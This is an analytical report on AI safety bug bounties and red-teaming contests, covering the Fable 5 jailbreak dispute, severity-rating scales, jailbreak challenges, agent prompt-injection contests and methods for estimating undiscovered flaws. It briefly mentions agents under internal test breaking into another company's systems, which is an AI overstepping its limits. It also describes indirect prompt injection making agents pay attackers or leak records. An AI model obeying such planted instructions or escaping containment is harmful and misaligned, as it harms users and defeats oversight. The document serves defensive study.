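Few people seem to have received much. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counts six rewarded vulnerabilities in total, with an average payout over the latest three months of $250, the programme's minimum. OpenAI's launch announcement contains no results to check these figures against.

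The post also dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced the public launch. Both dates could be right if OpenAI ran the programme privately first, but the announcement does not mention an earlier phase. Six rewards would be roughly one every two months if counted from July 2025, but at least two a month if counted from the public launch. By comparison, OpenAI's security bounty rewarded about nine submissions a month in its first two years.

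According to the post, the most likely explanation for the small number of rewards is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Other possibilities are that few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI was defining valid reports narrowly to save money. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing how many reports were submitted and why some were rejected. Six acceptances out of ten reports would suggest that few people were looking, while six out of 5,000 would suggest either very poor reports or very strict staff.

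The low average could mean either that testers found only minor problems or that staff rated serious problems as minor. Outsiders could tell the difference only if they had the reports and an agreed way to rate them.

### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of one report led to the withdrawal of two AI models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, which had cybersecurity filters, was for the public. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing to help them defend computer systems.

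Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

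Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. without details of the security concern, and that the government had described its evidence only orally. Anthropic believed that the order rested on a report the company had reviewed, which showed the model finding a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

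Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only routine defensive work, which its filters blocked as a precaution.

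These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not already get, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have gotten Fable to do. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and Anthropic considers Mythos better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. An official who saw Fable do a simple forbidden task might reasonably have worried that the same technique would work on a harder one. Anthropic found no sign that it did, but a handful of easy examples could not rule it out. Most of what is known about the government's reasoning also comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome.

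The exploit code makes the finding harder to classify. After the dispute, Anthropic published a list of filter categories that puts exploit development among the high-risk activities Fable should block. The safeguard had therefore failed at something it was meant to do, even though the result was of little use to an attacker.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government approved access to Mythos for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

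Techzine agreed in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. Withdrawing the model would have been right if the finding had been as serious as the government seems to have feared, because the repair took more than two weeks. The disagreement was about whether the finding was that serious. Anthropic observed afterwards that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks were most urgent, and governments had none for deciding when to act.

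### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score the severity of vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for a similar system for AI, because if nobody can eliminate jailbreaks, organisations need a standard way to decide which ones to deal with first. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of such a standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

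| Axis | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
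| Discoverability | The technique takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | The technique is public or very easy to find |

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

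Graders may set the final rating above the calculated level but not below it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced one very dangerous result, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, if engineers have no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if it becomes worse when combined with other known flaws. The rule prevents a company from overriding a high score with a lower rating, but it does less to stop the company from giving low scores on the four axes.

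The scale handles unreliable failures more flexibly than OpenAI's 50 per cent rule. A jailbreak that needs many retries gets a lower score for weaponisation but still counts. If an expert has to pick out the few correct answers from many wrong ones, the capability gain is lower too, because the attacker is supplying the expertise. Graders can still give a high rating to an unreliable technique that has produced something very dangerous.

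### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. In two of its hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model that month and it finds Log4Shell when no other tool can. The jailbreak gives an attacker something new and valuable, so it receives a serious rating. In a third example, someone gets a present-day model to do essentially the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0.

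Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do makes sense for deciding which repair is most urgent. Engineers who stop a model from finding Log4Shell today protect almost nobody, since an attacker can use a free scanner. But the rating doesn't measure how much danger the public is in. Suppose a rival company releases a poorly protected model that will help anyone write a certain kind of attack. Ratings for jailbreaks that unlock the same help in better-protected models would then drop towards zero, even as such attacks became more likely. If several companies have the same weakness, each can point to the others to justify giving its own a low rating.

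Ratings can also rise over time. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted tester keeps it secret, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online. Staff who rate a report only on arrival could be relying on an outdated rating within days.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0, because weaker models could reproduce everything in the report. The government and Anthropic would then have had a specific question to settle, whether the capability gain was really zero. A government expert might have asked Anthropic to try the technique on harder tasks before accepting the score. The scale also uses the same comparison with other models that Anthropic relied on during the dispute. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, but it is a reason for people outside the company to help set the rules.

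### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's six members in June were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* points out that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but the outlet could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it.

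The Forum kept the four axes, with slightly different names, and scores each from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood combine into a final rating from low to critical. Separating them helps a reader see whether a jailbreak rated medium is very dangerous but hard to use, or easy to use but fairly harmless.

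The Forum also gave capability gain more influence. In Anthropic's draft, a capability gain score of zero ends the calculation, but above zero the four scores are added together. In the Forum's version, capability gain serves as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should stop a jailbreak that offers attackers very little from getting a high rating just because it is famous and easy to use.

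The two versions also define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic reserved it for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly accelerate experts. The Forum's version gives the top score of three when a jailbroken model can carry out attacks about as well as it could with no safeguards. To judge this, a grader would need to know what the model can do without safeguards, and usually only the developer and a few official testers have access to the model in that form.

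The Forum states that a score of zero does not make a jailbreak harmless. Companies should handle such a jailbreak through their ordinary policies and security ratings. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 while it collects comments until 21 December.

Both scales cover only cybersecurity, so neither would help much with the e-mail assistant, whose flaw lets an attacker get somebody else's document without giving him a new skill. Microsoft's approach is more useful for such cases. According to Business Standard, Microsoft advises judging severity by the consequences, such as unauthorised access to information or automated actions, and not by the technique.

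### Companies as graders of their own models

Even with a shared scale, the company chooses the scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to score findings low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a successful universal jailbreak damages that claim. They also complain that companies often keep their rubrics secret, and that one company might barely care about a finding that another treats as extremely serious.

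Gleave and Barton-Cooper rely mostly on personal experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. They report that even with these contacts, companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. This shows that testers and companies disagree, but not that the companies are usually wrong. Testers have an incentive to overrate severity, since a higher rating brings them more money and prestige, while companies have the opposite incentive. A fair test would give the same set of old reports to company staff and independent experts, without telling either group the original ratings. If the companies' ratings were consistently lower than the experts', the charge that companies underrate severity would be much stronger.

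Companies also have good reasons to want control over ratings. Their staff can see information that outsiders cannot. Anthropic, for example, requires Fable customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which should help it find out whether anyone else has used a reported technique. Graders may also have to read instructions for making a weapon, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Outside graders can also rate a finding as too severe. If Anthropic was right about Fable, a government cut off hundreds of millions of people over a minor finding, with little published evidence.

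These are good reasons for a company to take part in the rating and to decide how to respond, but less convincing reasons for it to have the final word on severity. An outside expert could have checked whether other public models reproduced Amazon's results without seeing any of Anthropic's customer data.

### Appeals

Testers who think a company has underrated their report often have no one to appeal to. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants who had signed the non-disclosure agreement would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission.

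Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeals process. The company would first publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist in, say, biosecurity to tell whether a report met the criteria. If a tester disputed the company's rating, an independent expert would assess the report against that rubric. The company could still override the expert, but its leaders would have to approve the decision. The company's overrides would also appear in published totals, so the public could see if, for example, it had overridden 18 of the 20 appeals in which experts sided with testers.

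Because the company keeps the power to decide, this is less ambitious than the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed, but it should be easier for companies to accept. Its effect depends on whether anyone cares about the published totals, and a programme that rewards only a handful of reports a year would produce too few appeals to reveal a pattern. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside organisation to grade reports for all the leading companies using one rubric.

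Appeals also take time. If an expert needs six weeks to overturn a low rating, a thief may find the flaw before then, even if the tester eventually gets her money. Anthropic has promised to begin temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. But during an appeal the severity is still unconfirmed, so the rules would have to state which rating applies until the expert decides. Using the higher one would protect users sooner, but it would also let any tester trigger emergency measures by filing an appeal. The expert could filter out the weakest claims with a quick first look within a day or two.

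## What public programmes have found, and whether it came before harm

OpenAI has published few results from its safety bounties, but other organisers have given fuller accounts of who took part, what they found and what they won. Readers can use these accounts to check whether the findings came before any harm.

### Two early tests of Anthropic's filters

In two early tests, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a user's requests and the model's answers and block detailed help with weapons. The second test, from 3 to 10 February 2025, was open to the public. Participants tried to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Exactly 339 people also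 passed the first level, so the participant count may leave out others who tried and failed to pass it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have announced that the filters had withstood it. Anthropic judged that one participant had used a universal jailbreak, that another's was borderline, and that the other two had needed several different jailbreaks. It had offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to pass every level. It later decided to reward the other two as well, which brought the total to $55,000.

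Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week so that everyone attacked the same system. In a real product, it could have updated the filters and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. Participants also had an automatic grader that immediately showed whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier, invitation-only test. 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 were active. Over two months they spent roughly 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine reports met it on more than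 six. When the researchers required the full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes.

Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a mistake in how its engineers had installed the filters. The report did not count against the filters themselves, but it was still a useful warning, because a criminal could exploit an installation mistake as well as a flaw in the filters.

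### What the comparison suggests about crowd size

The public challenge had almost twice as many participants as the invited programme but about a fifth fewer hours of work in total. Its participants averaged 11 hours each, compared with 26 in the invited programme. These figures are not enough to conclude that many people searching briefly do better than a selected group searching for longer, although that would fit Maillart and colleagues' advice to recruit new testers.

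However, the tests differed in other ways. The filters in the invited programme were a prototype that refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made harmful answers hard to get but the prototype impractical as a product. Anthropic had since developed a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. The public challenge also had fewer questions on a narrower subject, and participants could check answers as often as they liked, whereas those in the invited programme generally had one retry after feedback.

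Chance could also explain the result. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, there is about a 58 per cent chance that a random group of 183 will include nobody who can. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for using larger crowds, but better evidence that a developer should not treat one clean result from a few hundred people as final.

Both tests took place before Anthropic used the filters in its products, so engineers had time to improve them. The company promised to use the results in later versions, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the results identified areas for Anthropic to re-examine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, for which Anthropic again used testers from HackerOne, along with the British and US government institutes and FAR.AI.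 It is unclear which of the successor's features, if any, came from the winning jailbreaks.

The warning came early for the filters, but the model they protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was already on sale without them. When Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks on a version of the model without the filters, 86 per cent succeeded, compared with 4.4 per cent with the filters on.

### DEF CON 31

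The first large public event of this kind was at the DEF CON conference in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Participants could choose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to invent a law. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 6,384 submissions over two and a half days. The judges accepted 2,702 of these, or 42 per cent, although the slides give the rate as 45.39 per cent. Three winners each received a graphics processor worth $4,500.

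Success rates varied by task. ITPro Today reports that 76 per cent of submissions on faulty mathematics succeeded, compared with 61 per cent on false geography and 45 per cent on false legal information. The journalists concluded that it was hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them say something untrue.

The event was more useful as a survey of chatbots in general than as a warning to any one company. According to parts of the final report reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the published conversations do not identify the vendor. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied products with several layers of safeguards, so the overall rates combine results from very different systems. The following year's event was much smaller, but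 it had one named target and staff on hand who could change the target's documentation.

### Gray Swan's contests for agents

Gray Swan, a security company, has since run much larger contests, mostly against agents. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, it and the UK AI Security Institute tested agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. Participants tried to make each agent break a particular rule it had been given, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every job. The company awarded $171,800 in prizes.

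*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the contest, gives success rates per session, and a session can include several attempts. Participants succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions when they gave the agent instructions directly, and in 27.1 per cent when they hid instructions in material the agent would read. The second method, called indirect prompt injection, is how a thief would attack the e-mail assistant.

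Several of the 22 models were still unreleased, so the warnings about them came before any customer could be harmed. It is hard to tell from the published results what their developers then changed.

In late 2025, Gray Swan held a smaller contest devoted to indirect prompt injection. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, usually, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report large differences among the 13 models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, and at least once in only 13 of the 37 scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time, and at least once in every scenario.

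These rates are probably higher than a criminal would achieve, because participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. But an agent may read thousands of messages a day, so even a rate far below 0.5 per cent could cause regular losses.

| Programme | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes | Prize money per success | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
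| Anthropic, invited | 183 active | 113 reports | No universal jailbreak | $95,000 | None to divide by | Developed filters that refuse fewer harmless requests |
| Anthropic, public, 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | 4 passed every level | $55,000 | $13,750 | Promised to use the results in later versions |
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 submissions | 2,702 | $13,500 in hardware | $5 | Organisers released the conversations for research |
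| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | $171,800 | $2.77 | Researchers turned 4,700 attacks into a test for other models |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | About 272,000 | 8,648 | $40,000 | $4.63 | Developers and government institutes received data |

The prices per success are not comparable. Anthropic paid thousands of dollars to each person who defeated a whole set of questions, whereas Gray Swan counted every differently worded attack that worked, even if hundreds exposed the same weakness. This counting method may explain why successes in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest rose roughly in line with attempts, while Maillart and colleagues had found diminishing returns in software bounties. A developer whose models were successfully attacked 8,648 times could have far fewer flaws to fix.

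Gray Swan now runs these contests regularly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. On 20 October, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with its largest competition so far, which offered $300,000. Kahn names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors, and reports that new scenarios were due each week until 2 November. The targets include the software that companies build around a model to turn it into a working agent, which makes the contest more realistic than an attack on the model alone. The Beam report describes the contest as the largest and most realistic challenge to date, but Reflection AI is one of the sponsors.

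The bigger prizes may be necessary. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the contests began in September 2024, good testers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have become more robust since then, and attacks on agents take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to compete. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract new competitors.

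### Whether findings apply to other models

A contest can test only the models that exist when it takes place. Developers replace their models every few months, so the findings are of little use as a warning unless they also apply to later models.

After the spring 2025 contest, researchers chose 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, but the attacks worked on them too. With one attempt per scenario, attacks succeeded in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models.

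Dziemian and colleagues did a similar test with 2,679 attacks from the later contest, including on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The attacks worked 16 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45 per cent of the time on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model was more robust but still had some of the same weaknesses. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because participants had attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro during the contest and nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 3 Pro. There is also no sign that the contest caused the improvement.

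Attacks carried over much more often from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that the most widely effective attacks may exploit weaknesses in how models follow instructions in general.

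If so, a company should treat a successful attack on a competitor's well-protected model as a warning about its own. But it may not learn of the attack, because Gray Swan gave each participating developer only the attacks on its own models and on models anyone can download. Only the British and US institutes received the complete data.

The same contest provides better evidence about crowd size than the two Anthropic tests. A single participant submitted a whole family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the other 463 participants might have missed the most general weakness found in the contest. An organiser cannot know beforehand who will find such a weakness, which is a good reason to admit many people.

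### Websites that try to make agents pay

To show early warning, a case needs a dated public finding and a later, dated instance of real harm of the same kind. Indirect prompt injection is the best candidate from the contests. Gray Swan published its first results on agents on 9 May 2025, and the research paper that July listed illicit financial actions among the failures.

Criminals were trying the same thing within a year. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (April 2026) described searches of the public web by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Forcepoint found pages with hidden instructions for agents to send money. Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

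*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave an agent a wallet in a closed test environment and tried 26 models, four of which made the payment. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's real wallet had received no payment of the requested amount. The sites show that somebody was attempting the crime, but with no confirmed victim, this was not yet an incident.

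Two of the four models that paid had already done badly in public contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the late 2025 contest, and the paper on the spring contest had singled out Llama 3.3 70B as especially vulnerable to attacks developed on other models. Anyone choosing a model for a shopping agent could have read both results months before Zscaler's test. CAISI recommends contests partly so that businesses can compare models before adopting them.

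This is evidence for early warning, with two qualifications. Researchers had already described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and the Inverse Scaling Prize had included a simpler version of the failure, so Gray Swan's participants measured a known danger. The warning also does not seem to have removed the weakness, since both models still failed more than a year after the first contest, perhaps because developers concentrate on protecting their newest models while customers keep using older ones.

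### A report that went unanswered

The clearest case of a warning that came before an incident, with dates for both, began with a private report rather than a bounty or contest. Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort the problem reports users posted online. On 1 January 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan told the company that an attacker could exploit this agent to gain access to the system Cline used to publish its software. Cline admits it did not act until he made the flaw public on 9 February.

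On 17 February, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline's software, which installed another program without users' consent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes this to the same kind of attack. Cline described the extra program as harmless and withdrew the release the same day.

Cline had 47 days' warning before the incident but did not respond for the first 39. It did not finish the repair in the remaining eight days, and a stolen credential that allowed its holder to publish software still worked on 17 February. Khan's publication of the flaw prompted Cline to respond, but it may also have led to the attack by revealing the flaw to the attacker. The available dates don't show whether it did.

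Khan met the first condition for early warning by finding and reporting the flaw in time. Cline did not meet the other two, because it neither recognised that the report was serious nor completed the repair. Paying Khan a bounty would have helped only if it had also made somebody read his report. Gray Swan's results had been public for nine months by then, and anyone at Cline who had taken them seriously would have had reason to limit what an agent reading strangers' messages could access.

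### Warnings that led to a fix

Some warnings led to repairs, including CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent and the DEF CON finding about OLMo's legal advice. Anthropic's filters are a less certain case, because the company promised improvements without saying which findings led to which changes.

None of these examples proves that a warning prevented harm. Proof would require the date of a failed attempt to exploit the flaw after it was repaired. A developer could find such attempts by checking old reports against its records of blocked requests, and could publish how often the same attacks had appeared since the repair. For now, there is good evidence that outsiders find flaws before criminals use them, some evidence that developers then fix those flaws, and very little evidence of what would have happened without the warnings.

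### Failures that users met first

In other cases, the public programme came after the complaints, as with Twitter's photo cropping. Sometimes users exposed the failure without any programme, as with the Bing chatbot's strange replies.

False legal information is a similar case. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers who had cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. In August, too late to warn those lawyers, participants at DEF CON 31 demonstrated that chatbots would invent laws. Their 45 per cent success rate helped to show how common the problem was.

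Two thousand contest participants can't try as many things as millions of ordinary users do in a day. Participants also prefer certain targets. At DEF CON 31, they held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number, but only 435 about false laws and 191 about models treating minority groups inconsistently. Extracting a secret makes a better story, and success is easier to verify.

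Some failures happen without anyone attacking the system. The DEF CON 31 report concluded that people who chat naturally with a model and tell it about themselves can accidentally lead it to say what they want to hear. A customer may experience this every day without thinking of it as a flaw, let alone looking for a bounty programme that accepts it. Companies would probably learn of such failures sooner from complaints and surveys than from contests.

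### Failures beyond the public's reach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the break-in the following month. No public programme could have found the danger beforehand, because outsiders had no access to the tests in which it arose.

Hired testers can see more than the public. Besides its open contests, Gray Swan runs private ones for AI developers, in which vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements sometimes attack models that have no safeguards. These tests show what a model could do if every filter failed, which nobody can learn from the public version. Some testers can also read a safety monitor's reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute did with ChatGPT Agent, so they can look for the cause of a failure as well as the failure itself.

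A tester who receives a model for a few weeks before release doesn't see the developer's other experiments. A developer could give outside evaluators who work at the company for long periods access to training runs, internal tests and the records of what agents did in them. These evaluators could object to a badly isolated test before it started. They would need permission to see unreleased work and a way to stop it or report it to someone outside the company, and the company could refuse either. There would also be few of them, so they would be unlikely to replace the one contestant in 464 who thinks of something nobody else has tried.

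Contests that use agents need similar precautions. Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan attacks its own test environments to find ways out of them, hires others to do the same, and watches for agents that may have escaped. A human participant must direct every agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't.

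## Estimating what a programme has missed

The flaws that outsiders report are a sample of the flaws in a product, and that sample can help estimate how many were missed. Medical researchers use similar methods when nobody in a drug trial has had a side effect, and ecologists use them to estimate how many species they have yet to find. An organiser can apply these methods to a bounty or challenge if staff have kept the right figures. However, each method assumes something about how people search, and testers often don't search that way.

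### No failures so far

If testers try a system *n* times and it never fails, its failure rate could be zero, or it could be low enough for the testers to have been lucky. If the tries are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones, (1 − *q*)ⁿ, drops to 5 per cent when the failure rate *q* is about 3/*n*. This gives a 95 per cent upper bound:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/*n*.

If 1,000 tries produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Testers would need three million tries without a failure to lower that bound to one in a million.

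The formula assumes each try is an independent sample of the requests customers will make, but testers adapt. Someone who gets a refusal rewords her request, so 1,000 variations on one idea may reveal little more than the first few. Testers also improve with practice, and in Anthropic's 2025 challenge every winner needed more than five days. But testers want the system to fail and most customers don't, so the bound may be much too high for ordinary use. Counting people instead of tries is safer. If 300 people search separately and none succeeds, the bound on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort is 1 per cent.

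The bound also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's replies to real users for new kinds of misbehaviour. The simple formula would give a bound of about 0.0004 per cent, but they claimed only that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies. Their limit is seven times as high because they assumed that their automated search would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

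### Kinds of flaw seen only once

Once reports start to arrive, an organiser can ask whether they still bring anything new. If many kinds of flaw have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. The Good–Turing formula, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, turns this into a probability:

chance that the next valid report shows a new kind ≈ *f*₁/*n*,

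where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the number of valid reports. To illustrate, if 30 kinds have appeared once in 200 reports, the chance is 15 per cent. The reasoning is easy to check by removing one of the 200 reports at random. In 30 cases out of 200, that report would be the only one of its kind, so it would have been new to someone who had read the other 199.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, treats software bugs as species in this way and adds an estimate of the total. If *S* kinds have appeared so far, *f*₁ of them once and *f*₂ of them twice, then

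total kinds ≈ *S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

Suppose the 200 reports in the illustration cover 50 kinds, of which 10 appeared twice. The estimated total is 95, which leaves 45 kinds still missing. Böhme's formulas predict that another 200 reports would reveal about 22 of them and reduce the chance that the next report reveals a new kind to about 8 per cent. A company could use this forecast to decide whether to keep a programme open.

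These estimates are rough when there are few reports. According to *STADS* (2018), a longer account of the species approach, the formula's mean squared error is less than 1/*n* for *n* reports, which implies a typical error of up to 7 percentage points with 200 reports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a stricter guarantee, which holds with 95 per cent confidence for any mix of kinds. Under that guarantee, the 15 per cent estimate could be off by up to 36 points, and a company would need more than 10,000 reports to reduce the margin to 5 points.

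A larger problem is that reports to a bounty are not independent draws. If only the first reporter gets paid, testers have little reason to send in a flaw that others have probably reported. Common flaws then look rare, and the estimate comes out too high. Automated tools that flood a programme with duplicates can make it too low. If staff treat every rewording of an attack as a new kind, *f*₁ rises and the programme seems to have found only a small share of the flaws.

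The 15 per cent is also a share of reports, not of uses. If the 200 reports came from 100,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of failure is 30/100,000, or 0.03 per cent. Even this figure is for testers, not customers. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026), which applies the same idea to software defects, points out that a bug report doesn't show how many users encountered the bug.

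### When to stop testing

A developer who recalculates the Good–Turing figure after every test, and stops as soon as it looks good, will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops, and describes it as a bet. A gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session has fallen below some limit, say 10 per cent. In the simplest version, each session without a new kind multiplies his money by 1.1, and each new kind cuts it to a tenth. If the true chance were still above 10 per cent, he would have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times his stake, so testing can stop when he gets there. Starting with 32 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure would be enough, close to the 30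 that the 3/*n* formula requires.

In practice, new kinds of failure keep interrupting the run. Li and colleagues tried a refined version on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10 per cent. Using an imperfect automatic judge for most of the labelling cut the number of verified labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

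The method can also correct for testers trying a different mix of tasks than customers do. If a task makes up 10 per cent of the testing but 1 per cent of real use, a new failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. This works only if the developer knows both shares. A company that assigns tasks to hired testers can know them, but the organiser of an open contest can't control what people try.

### Two teams and their overlap

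Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. For flaws, two teams search separately, and the flaws that both find take the place of the marked fish. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, then

total flaws ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂/*m*.

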